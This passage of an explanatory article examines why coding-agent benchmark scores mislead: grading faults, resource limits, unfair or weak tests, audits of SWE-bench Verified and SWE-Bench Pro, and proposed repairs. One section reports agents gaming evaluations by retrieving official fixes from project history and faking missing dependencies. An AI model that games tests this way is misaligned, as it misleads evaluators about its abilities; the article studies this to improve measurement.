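*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*g* = *g* + *p*(1 − *e* − *g*)

The table works this out for two agents with *e* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.05.

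| True rate | Calculation | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.85 | 81.5% |
| 80% | 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.85 | 73.0% |

Both scores are too low, and the gap between the agents has shrunk from 10 points to 8.5. Distinguishing the agents with the same confidence takes almost twice as many tasks, because the gap is smaller and scores nearer 50% vary more by chance. On this benchmark, a perfect agent would score 90%, and an agent that solved nothing would score 5%.

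Wrong rejections matter more as agents improve. Suppose the harness rejects 5% of correct solutions (*e* = 5%) and accepts no incorrect ones (*g* = 0). An agent that truly solves half the tasks then fails 52.5% of the tasks, and the harness causes fewer than one in twenty of those failures. An agent that truly solves 98% fails 6.9%, and the harness causes about 71% of those failures. A benchmark can therefore become misleading after working well for years, even if nothing in it has changed.

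In principle, an evaluator could solve the formula for *p* using the measured score, but *e* and *g* are hard to find. Grading the reference fix gives a poor estimate of *e* because that fix is only one correct answer. A container can accept it and still reject other correct answers, as happened in Ding and colleagues' Go tasks.

### When faults don't affect all agents equally

The formula can be applied to a whole leaderboard only if *e* and *g* are the same for every agent, which requires the faults to be independent of what an agent can solve and how it works. If this holds and *e* + *g* is less than 1, the faults distort the scores without changing the agents' ranking.

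Environment faults can change the ranking of agents when they affect some agents more than others. Suppose agent A solves 80% of tasks and agent B solves 75%, and the harness rejects 10% of each agent's correct answers. It also accepts 5% of A's wrong answers but 30% of B's, because B looks for the official solution whenever it gets stuck. A then scores 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 73%, and B scores 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 75%. B scores two points higher than A even though its true solve rate is five points lower.

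Wrong rejections can place a weaker agent above a stronger one if they are concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose the tests for 10 of 100 tasks reject every answer. An agent that could solve 85 tasks, including all ten of these, scores 75%, while an agent that could solve 78 tasks but none of the ten still scores 78%.

### How much scores vary when nothing changes

An agent's benchmark score can vary between runs even when the environment stays the same, so a difference between two scores is not necessarily caused by the environment. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in twelve configurations, running each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The strongest model, Devstral-2, scored between 61.8% and 65.0% with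 the same settings and tools. Results still varied when the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, was set to zero.

A change of two or three points between single runs may be due to chance. Averaging several runs reduces this random error, but not the error caused by a missing library or a faulty grading script, which affects every run in the same way.

### The making of SWE-bench Verified

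In 2024, OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, but worried that the benchmark underestimated them. It found three main faults: some tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue, some issue descriptions were too vague, and the environments were sometimes hard to set up reliably.

OpenAI and SWE-bench's developers addressed the environment faults by building the Docker harness described at the start. To find the other two faults, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and on whether its tests might reject valid solutions, with higher ratings being worse. OpenAI removed every task that any of the three rated 2 or 3 on either fault, along with any that had another major problem.

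OpenAI excluded any task that even one reviewer objected to, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers had flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with some overlap. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably too strict. From the roughly 540 remaining tasks, it selected 500, including as many as possible of those estimated to take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

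GPT-4o's best score with openly available tools rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new subset. If wrong rejections explained the whole difference, the original harness would have rejected about 52% of GPT-4o's correct answers (1 − 16/33.2). That is probably too high, since the subset also has a larger share of easy tasks. But OpenAI grouped tasks by difficulty and found that scores rose within each group, most clearly in the two easiest, so the change in difficulty can't explain the whole increase.

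It is unknown how much of the rise came from better environments. The reviewers rated descriptions and tests, not environments, and OpenAI did not publish a separate comparison of the old and new harnesses.

### Grading faults in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded another 89. They sorted these by main defect, and the largest category was the 247 tasks with faults in the environment or the grading program.

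Most of these were grading faults. In 223 of the 247 tasks, the only specific repair was to the scripts, parsers or lists used for grading. Only three of the discarded tasks had an image that made grading impossible. One of these images lacked SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware device for storing encryption keys, so a test that needed it was skipped, and the harness counted that as a failure.

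Some faults appeared only when an agent did careful work. One task requires a change to Flipt's tracing settings, and a correct change also updates a sample configuration file that the tests read. The hidden test patch edits the same file. When the old harness tried to apply that patch on top of the agent's version, the edits conflicted and the agent failed. An agent that had left the sample file alone might have passed, because the test patch would have updated it. Such conflicts caused 44 failed runs across Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. The new harness restores these files before it applies the test patch, and no run has failed this way since.

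Other faults depended on the machine. A plugin that runs Python tests in parallel started up to 128 processes on small test files and crashed before running any tests. Dan and colleagues limited it to four processes. For many Go tasks, the harness ran every test in the repository. Running only the relevant packages' tests on 253 tasks removed out-of-memory failures and timeouts.

Eleven systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the new version. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, failed only four. Clearer task descriptions account for part of the rise in scores, so the harness can't account for all of it. Every task is now solved by at least one system, so no remaining fault makes a task impossible.

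### Only repositories that install

A benchmark that grades every answer correctly can still give a misleading score if its tasks are unrepresentative. An agent's true success rate, *p*, depends on which repositories the benchmark includes, and a repository that nobody could install contributes no tasks.

Vergopoulos and colleagues used SetUpAgent to build two broader benchmarks than SWE-bench. SWA-Bench has 535 tasks from 44 Python applications, whereas SWE-bench's 12 repositories are all libraries. SWEE-Bench has 885 tasks from 366 typically much less popular projects, with a median of 365 GitHub stars compared with about 16,000 for SWE-bench. The table gives the success rates of the coding agent AutoCodeRover on equal-sized samples from the three benchmarks.

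| Model | SWE-bench | SWEE-Bench | SWA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

GPT-4o's score is 39% lower on the applications than on SWE-bench in relative terms, which matches the preprint's "up to 40%". Vergopoulos and colleagues reported up to 60% in the version they published later in 2025. GPT-4o mini scored about the same on every benchmark, so GPT-4o's lead over it fell from 8.4 points to 1.8. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved ahead of GPT-4o on the applications, but only by about three tasks, which could easily be chance.

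One reason is that the fixes are larger. The reference fix changes an average of 104 lines in SWA-Bench, 170 in SWEE-Bench and 41 in SWE-bench, and agents succeeded less often with larger fixes. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the older solutions during training. On SWA-Bench, it solved 12.2% of the tasks from before its training cutoff and 7.2% of the later ones (p = 0.03). Neither of the other models showed a statistically significant drop.

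These results show that the choice of repositories matters, but they don't measure the effect of leaving out those that won't install. SetUpAgent failed on most of the projects it tried, so those projects supplied no tasks for scoring agents. Projects with complicated builds might well be harder to repair too. But a developer who uses a coding agent usually has a working installation already, so a project that is hard to install isn't necessarily hard to fix.

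### Tasks that an evaluator leaves out

Evaluators also leave out tasks that don't run on their machines. Epoch AI omits 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but later repaired the others and now uses all 500. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. It also used 477 for o3 and o4-mini, as Epoch AI notes in an article on the difficulties of benchmarking.

The effect is usually small. GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% on a public leaderboard that uses all 500 tasks, and it would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes. Including those 16 tasks can lower a score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if a model solved every other task and none of the 16.

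For a subset of 477 tasks, the possible error is larger. A model that solves 75% of them would score between 71.6% and 76.2% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23. The subset and full-set scores probably differ by much less. But leading models are often only a point or two apart, so checking that two scores come from the same tasks is useful.

### Memory, processors and time limits

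The same image can also give different results on different machines. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but stopped any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard's hosting service enforces this limit less strictly.

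Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with six settings, from a strict limit to no limit. The model, tools and tasks stayed the same.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No clear change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

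The first increase removed most of the crashes but barely changed the success rate. Anthropic found that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. An infrastructure error rate of 5.8% therefore doesn't mean that *e* is 5.8%, because *e* counts only the correct answers that the harness loses.

Once the limit exceeded three times the recommendation, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so avoided crashes can explain less than half of the gain. The agent could also now try approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing Python's standard data science libraries, which uses up a small container's memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under either limit. A lenient limit therefore helps some models more than others, and it's not obvious which limit is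 fairer.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised success by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Ding and colleagues found almost no effect when they regraded finished work with a quarter of a processor core. They varied processing power, not memory, but together the results suggest that resource limits matter mostly while the agent is working, when it may install large libraries or run several programs at once.

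A six-point effect could reorder much of a leaderboard. Snorkel AI, a training-data company, lists the top ten entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at between 77.3% and 84.7%, each with a margin of error of two to three points. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when someone compares a leaderboard score with one that a laboratory measured on its own machines. Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences of less than three points unless the conditions are known to match. It also advises benchmark makers to specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain.

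In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Eight had too few resources for at least one valid approach. Another nine had stopped working properly because something they downloaded had changed, even though the benchmark stored its images. Most agents then scored higher, though by different amounts. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. Some repairs changed instructions, so this gain is not purely an environment effect.

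Time limits affect scores in much the same way as memory limits. Dan and colleagues gave each system 50 minutes per task and graded whatever change existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks but still passed 65 of them. If it had solved the other 13 with more time, its score would have risen from 94.9% to 96.9%, level with GPT-6 Astra. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets resource limits using Anthropic's method and allows eight hours for every task. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5, which generates far more text than Claude Opus 5, still sometimes does.

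### Answers within the agent's reach

Another weakness of benchmarks made from public repositories is that the solutions are already public. If the image includes the repository's later history, or the container can reach the internet, the agent can find the official fix and copy it. The harness accepts the copied fix because it is correct.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, measured the effect in June 2026. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro in the standard environment and 73.0% in a sealed one, which had no project history and allowed only package downloads. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor has a stake in the subject because it promotes its own private benchmark, but Composer's score fell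 the most.

Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) summarises a similar comparison by Zheng and colleagues. After they sealed the environment, GLM-5.2's score fell from 78.8% to 57.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell only from 50.0% to 49.1%. The gap between the two models shrank from about 29 points to about 8.

The score formula gives a rough estimate of how strongly the leaks affected each model. If the sealed score is the true rate *p* and *e* is zero, *g* is the score increase in the open environment divided by the share of tasks the model could not solve.

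| Model | Sealed score | Open score | Implied *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.3% | 78.8% | 50% |
| Composer 2.5 | 54.0% | 74.7% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.1% | 50.0% | 2% |

Three of the models passed about half of the tasks they could not otherwise solve, and the fourth passed almost none. These figures may be somewhat too high, because sealing an environment also removes legitimate help such as online documentation. But no plausible correction would make the four rates equal, so the assumption of a shared *g* fails here.

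How often an agent looks up answers is a poor measure of how much this raises its score. An auditing model classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, or about 55% of all tasks, as cases where it had retrieved the fix. Sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. In a similar result from Dan and colleagues, a frontier model succeeded on 351 tasks by copying published solutions, and it still solved 237 of them when GitHub was blocked.

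This may also explain why Jain measured almost no change in Claude Opus 4.6's score, despite reports that it cheated. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, judged that the model had cheated in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference series, the model tried to recover the fix from the project history in 25% of runs, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. Some attempts probably failed, and others probably produced an answer that the model would have found anyway. The tests also used different instructions, which Jain found can affect how often models look for the fix.

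Evaluators now often close the routes through which solutions leak to agents. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI removes the repository's later history and blocks network access. Poolside found leaks in all four agent benchmarks used in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, and reported scores from images with the later history removed. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar precautions, but warns that the official images may still be unprotected and that its own repairs may be incomplete. Published scores on the same benchmark may therefore differ in whether the agent could reach leaked solutions.

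Sealing can also lead an agent to fake a dependency it can no longer download. In a few of Dan and colleagues' runs, agents wrote a fake version of a missing Go library outside the files that made up their answer. Their work passed in the container they had used but failed when the harness applied the same answer in a fresh container, which lacked the fake library.

### Which faults change the order of agents

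If a fault affects *k* of a benchmark's *N* tasks, it can change the gap between two agents by at most *k*/*N*. The three SWE-Bench Pro images that prevented grading could have changed the gap by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the eight Terminal-Bench tasks with too few resources could have changed it by at most 9 percentage points. Leaked answers can affect every task, so their limit can be as high as 100 percentage points.

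The actual change depends on how differently the fault treats the agents.

| Fault | Which agents it affects most | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail at random | All agents' correct answers about equally | Little; scores and gaps shrink |
| A task that rejects every answer | Those that could have solved it | Can swap agents with similar scores |
| A few tasks left out by the evaluator | Those with unusual results on them | Can swap agents with similar scores |
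| Unrepresentative repositories | Those that do best on popular projects | Can be large |
| Tight memory or time limits | Those that work slowly or use heavy tools | Can be large |
| Answers within reach | Those that look for them | Large in measured cases |

Jain's results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual show that leaked answers can change an agent's rank by several places. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth in the open environment and last in the sealed one, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest effort setting, rose from fifteenth to eighth. Many neighbouring scores were less than a point apart, so small changes in rank mean little. But Composer 2.5's score fell by 7.5 points, more than the full range across repeated runs of any configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues.

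Repairing a fault can make old scores incomparable with new ones. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show how a change affects existing scores. The first number increases when the agent's environment changes, for example through a new memory limit, and everyone must run their agents again. The second increases when only the grading changes, so regrading the saved answers is enough. A change in the third number leaves existing scores valid.

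## What a passing environment does not prove

An environment's tests can grade agents wrongly even if the environment installs cleanly, rebuilds from its recipe and gives the same results every time. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. The before-and-after check is far from enough to show that a task is valid, because it tests only the unchanged code and the developers' own fix.

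In a valid task, the tests accept every correct change to the code and reject every incorrect one. The check shows only that they accept the reference fix and reject an empty change. They may still reject other correct changes (*e* in the score formula) or accept other incorrect ones (*g*), and rerunning the reference fix would not reveal either error.

### A correct fix that the tests reject

Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool named pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. In the SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551, a user reports that pyreverse ignores Python's type hints. For a class whose constructor takes `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

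The developers' pull request adds a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The tests import a name that the issue never mentions. An agent can solve the user's problem by reading the type hints inside an existing function, but the import then fails and pytest stops during test collection.

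| Change | Type hints in the diagram | Import | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Fails | Fail |
| Developers' fix | Yes | Works | Pass |
| Same behaviour, no function with that name | Yes | Fails | Fail |

Benchmark builders run the checks in the first two rows, and both give the correct result. The fault appears only in the third row, where someone has to write a different fix and show that it is correct.

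OpenAI calls such tests *narrow*, because they enforce a detail of one implementation. *Wide* tests check behaviour that the task doesn't describe. In sympy-18199, the issue reports that `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form *x*ⁿ = *a* (mod *p*), misses the root 0 when *p* divides *a*. The developers' pull request also fixed two other problems with the function, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the problem described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

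### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and one of SWE-Bench Pro in July. The audits differ in design, which matters when comparing their results.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
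| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task, and a second team for any fault they found | Five engineers per task, and separately a set of agents with a researcher making the final judgement |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 by the agent review, 249 by the engineers |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 hard tasks it reviewed, or 59.4%. People often repeat that figure as though it described all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but 82 is only about 16% of the full set. OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks, so the true share for the whole benchmark could be higher. Of the 82 faulty tasks, about 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and seven had other faults.

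Even 16% is a lot when the best scores are already high. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

In the Pro audit, the agents in the first review could run tests and search the repository, which helped them distinguish missing requirements from ones that the nearby code makes obvious. The engineers formed their own view before reading the pipeline's analysis. They were harsher than the agent review, especially about tests that check too little. They named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The 30% estimate mentioned earlier lies between the two reviews' overall results. OpenAI withdrew its advice to use SWE-Bench Pro.

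When Dan and colleagues repaired the same benchmark, they classified 141 tasks as having instructions that omit requirements, 15 as having instructions that contradict the tests, and 34 as having tests that check too little. The total is 190 tasks, or 26%, close to the figure from OpenAI's agent review. Most of the omitted requirements needed only a short addition to the instructions, such as an exact value or a function signature, so a task that OpenAI would call broken was often easy to fix.

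### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Tests can also be too weak and accept an incorrect fix. In the task seaborn-3010, the curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a Python charting library, should handle missing values in either `x` or `y`. The developers' test uses data with missing values in both. One agent's fix removed the missing values from `x` and `y` separately, then raised an error if their lengths differed. It passed the test but would fail on data with a missing value in only one of them.

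*UTBoost* looks for such cases by having GPT-4o write additional tests, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. It runs them on the reference fix and on every agent's fix that passed the original tests. If an agent's fix behaves differently from the reference fix, two people read the code and decide whether the original tests were too weak. This review is needed because a generated test can easily be too narrow itself, requiring some incidental choice made in the reference fix.

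*UTBoost* found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 fixes that had passed those tasks were wrong. Correcting for these and the parser errors mentioned earlier overturned 169 passes and changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, and both fell to 53.6%. The 26 tasks are a minimum, because *UTBoost* can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed, and it only finds problems that GPT-4o's tests check for.

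Weak tests can also miss damage to neighbouring features. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a Django example, django-14122. The task is to stop Django from adding a model's default ordering fields to the grouping in database queries that group their results. The test uses only default ordering, so a patch that breaks queries with an explicit order still passes. The pass-to-pass tests also miss the fault.

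### Names that the task leaves out

Tests that depend on an unstated name, like those for pylint-4551, seem to be common wherever a grader looks things up by name. *ALIAS* (2026) examined tasks in TLA+, a language for describing how computer systems should behave, and found that 78 of 111 descriptions omit a name the grader needs. For one task, five outputs with changed names failed the name-based grader but passed one that compares behaviour.

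Ding (October 2026) measured how omitted names relate to failure. Units with omitted names failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for other units. The names may not explain the whole 32-point gap, since code that introduces new functions could also be harder to write. The agents' ranking still held, as expected from the score formula when a fault affects all agents about equally.

Narrow tests do not always affect agents equally, because an agent may recall a required name that the issue doesn't give. In django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and solved the task. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A narrow test can therefore favour a model trained on the official fix over one that works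 out an equally good fix itself.

Badertdinov and colleagues give each of their tasks a label so that users can avoid such cases. A language model reads the issue, the tests and the reference fix, then assigns code A to a clean task or one of seven codes to a task with a *confounder*, something other than the agent's skill that could decide the result:

- B1: a correct fix may fail because of tests in unrelated parts of the project.
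- B2: the tests expect names that the issue doesn't give.
- B3: essential information is behind a link.
- B4: the issue doesn't make clear what the result should be.
- B5: the reference fix includes unrelated changes that the tests may need.
- B6: the task requires specialist knowledge that neither the issue nor the repository supplies.
- B7: the reference fix itself contains test code.

To see whether the labels mean anything, they compared clean and labelled tasks with a similar mix of languages and similarly large fixes.

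| Model | Clean, one attempt | Labelled, one attempt | Clean, three attempts | Labelled, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 4% | 34% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 0% | 34% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22% | 4% | 26% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22% | 6% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 4% | 26% | 6% |

The difference is large for every model, and extra attempts hardly help on labelled tasks, as one would expect if the obstacle were missing information rather than bad luck. But the comparison can't show how many of the failed fixes were correct, and vague issues may also lead agents to write worse code. Clean tasks aren't necessarily easy either, since the models still failed most of them.

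### What happens when the tests are loosened

Regrading old fixes with looser tests gives more direct evidence. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) first used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find tasks with overly strict tests. Each model judged whether the tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers might write after reading the task but not the tests or the official fix. A task counted as strict only if both models flagged it. On tasks whose strictness was already known, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

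The method flagged 117 tasks (23%) in SWE-bench Verified and 258 (35%) in SWE-Bench Pro. Its own errors probably don't distort the first figure much, since the same formula that relates a measured score to a true one gives a corrected rate of (0.234 − 0.04) / (0.89 − 0.04), or about 23%. But the error rates come from clear-cut cases, and nobody has measured the false-alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro.

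Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests' strict requirements and regraded 2,186 failed fixes from the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The loosened tests still had to accept the reference fix and reject the original code. They passed 61% of the previously failed fixes.

Some of those fixes are wrong, because looser tests also let more bad fixes through. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the fixes that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the fixes they inspected repaired the reported case but missed a closely related one, which the original test had been right to check.

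Counting every newly accepted fix would add 33 to 60 passes to each entry, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points. This is an upper limit on how much strict tests lower the agents' scores. Weak tests raise scores, possibly by just as much. Aggarwal and Hu report that the SWE-ABS project wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark, which rejected about 20% of the previously passing fixes from the top 30 entries. At that rate, an entry with 390 passes would lose about 78. The two errors partly cancel, so a score can look reasonable even when many individual verdicts behind it are wrong.

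Loosening the tests would change the rank of 28 of the 30 entries, some by up to ten places. This seems to conflict with Ding's stable ranking, but the entries are so close together that almost any change to the grading would reorder them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares each of the top 30 entries with the next one down. The median difference is one task, and none of the 29 differences is statistically significant.

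### Strict tests that catch real mistakes

An agent may fail a strict test because its fix broke something, as Badertdinov and colleagues point out about their own B1 label. Some models repaired the reported problem but then failed tests in other parts of the project, often because the fix had caused real damage there. A maintainer would reject such a fix, so a benchmark should count it as a failure.

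In Aggarwal and Hu's data, 51% of failed fixes on tasks that neither judge had flagged failed only the fail-to-pass tests. The rest also failed at least one regression test or had some other problem. On flagged tasks, 90% failed only the fail-to-pass tests. These figures suggest that regressions explain many failures on sound tasks but few on strict ones. Most failed fixes on strict tasks left existing behaviour intact but missed a requirement in the new tests.

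That requirement may still be reasonable. A developer who knows a project well would follow its conventions for error messages without being told, and an agent can learn them from the code. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the task and its tests, so they may have flagged details that an agent could work out from the repository. But the tests for another Django task, django-16667, require the string `"0-0-0"` when a user submits an impossibly large year. The issue specifies only that Django should not crash, and no convention would lead someone to that string.

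Critics can also object that audits of hard tasks exaggerate how common unfair tests are. Agents fail a task either because it is difficult or because its tests are unfair, so a sample of failures will contain a larger share of unfair tests than the whole benchmark does. Consistent with this, Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 entries had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries had solved. An audit of hard tasks therefore gives a poor estimate for the whole benchmark, but it is a suitable way to study why the best agents still fail.

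### What machine audits miss

OpenAI needed 93 developers for its 2024 review. Aggarwal and Hu's first step requires only one request per task to each of two models. OpenAI argues that better models have made faults much easier to find. It is now practical for builders to audit a benchmark before they publish it and again when agents improve.

Models still miss many faults. The system in *SpecGuard* (2026) tries to prove that a task and its tests conflict, and it succeeded in 62% of runs on SWE-bench tasks (1,301 of 2,094). Badertdinov and colleagues tested ways of removing vague issues from their collection and chose a prompt that was right for 83% of the issues it flagged but found only 10% of those that human reviewers had considered vague. That may be a sensible choice for a collection of 32,000 training tasks, since a false alarm throws away a good task, but it would be a poor one for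 a benchmark of 500.

Reviewing false alarms also takes time. In Dan and colleagues' last round of auditing, models and a human auditor flagged 200 tasks, and engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

A machine audit is more convincing when it produces code that can be run. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits the training collection SWE-Gym and never relies on a model's opinion alone. If a model flags a test as too strict, an agent must write a fix that follows the task description but differs from the reference fix in the disputed detail. The audit counts the test as faulty only if the test rejects that fix and the model rates the fix as a reasonable reading of the task. In effect, the agent fills in the third row of the pylint table. The model's rating is still a judgement, but people can read the fix and disagree.

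### Ways to repair a task

*Relic* (2026) gives a rule for deciding what needs repair: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." If a task requires a program that reads any valid JSON file, the tests may use a file the agent has never seen. If the task specifies only JSON and CSV, the tests must not also require YAML.

Each repair has its own risks.

| Repair | Fault it addresses | Risk |
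|---|---|---|
| State the missing requirement | Narrow or wide tests | The text gives away the solution |
| Loosen the test | Narrow tests | Wrong fixes pass |
| Add tests | Weak tests | The new tests are too strict |
| Discard the task | Any | The benchmark loses difficult tasks |

For pylint-4551, the first repair could be one sentence telling the agent to provide a function named `get_annotation` and specifying its inputs and output. Dan and colleagues follow this approach. The instructions must state any behaviour the tests check, without explaining how the reference fix achieves it. A second engineer, who has seen neither the original task nor the fix, then writes a solution from the new text, and the repair counts only if that solution passes. Unlike the before-and-after check, this tests whether a correct fix other than the reference can pass, although it tries only one.

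Stating a requirement without revealing the answer is hard. In the SWE-Gym audit, a repaired task had to pass the whole audit again, and two models had to agree that the new text leaked nothing. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts succeeded. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) reports that giving agents more names from the reference fix did not consistently increase the number of tasks they solved.

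Loosened tests can accept wrong answers. One of Aggarwal and Hu's repairs made a pylint test accept any absolute path containing "pylint", so a wrong answer such as `/tmp/pylint` would pass. Dan and colleagues never change a test to match the instructions, and they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with weak tests because their engineers did not write new tests.

OpenAI would prefer new benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. Such benchmarks avoid the mismatch between an old issue and a pull request that did more than the issue asked, but their task descriptions can still be incomplete. *TestJack* (2026) looked for behaviour that is in the reference solution but not in the task description, and that most otherwise successful agents omit. It found at least one example in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, whose descriptions people had written and reviewed. In the two tasks it examines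 closely, the official tests don't check the missing behaviour, so omitting it didn't lower the agents' scores.

### Publishing the audit with the score

Most readers see only a benchmark's headline score and can't tell how many of these faults lie behind it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that no leaderboard should appear without an *audit trail*, a record that accompanies the score. It would contain:

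- how people reviewed the tasks, and which they removed
- the names and other details that the tests require but the tasks don't state
- what the benchmark's makers did to stop solutions from leaking
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

A second score that excludes tasks flagged for doubtful tests might help readers interpret the overall score. In Aggarwal and Hu's figures, the top 30 entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others, or about 75% overall. A reader who saw both 75% and 88% would know that much of the shortfall is on the flagged tasks. The 88% isn't a corrected score, because the unflagged tasks are also easier on average.

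Labels for individual tasks would probably be the most useful part of the trail. Because the ratings from OpenAI's 2024 review are available, Aggarwal and Hu could measure the accuracy of their judges and Badertdinov and colleagues could test their filter. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two 2026 audits but not the labels. Outsiders can't check which 82 tasks it considered faulty, or recalculate a model's score without those tasks.

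A published list of hidden requirements could end up in training data and help later models pass without solving the tasks. This would do little further harm to SWE-bench Verified, since its tests and fixes are already public. The makers of a newer benchmark could publish the type of fault in each task and keep the exact names and values private.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on the Expert-SWE benchmark but did not disclose the tasks or how they were checked. Outsiders can't rerun a private benchmark to look for faults, as they can with a public one, so an audit trail would be their only evidence that the tests are fair.
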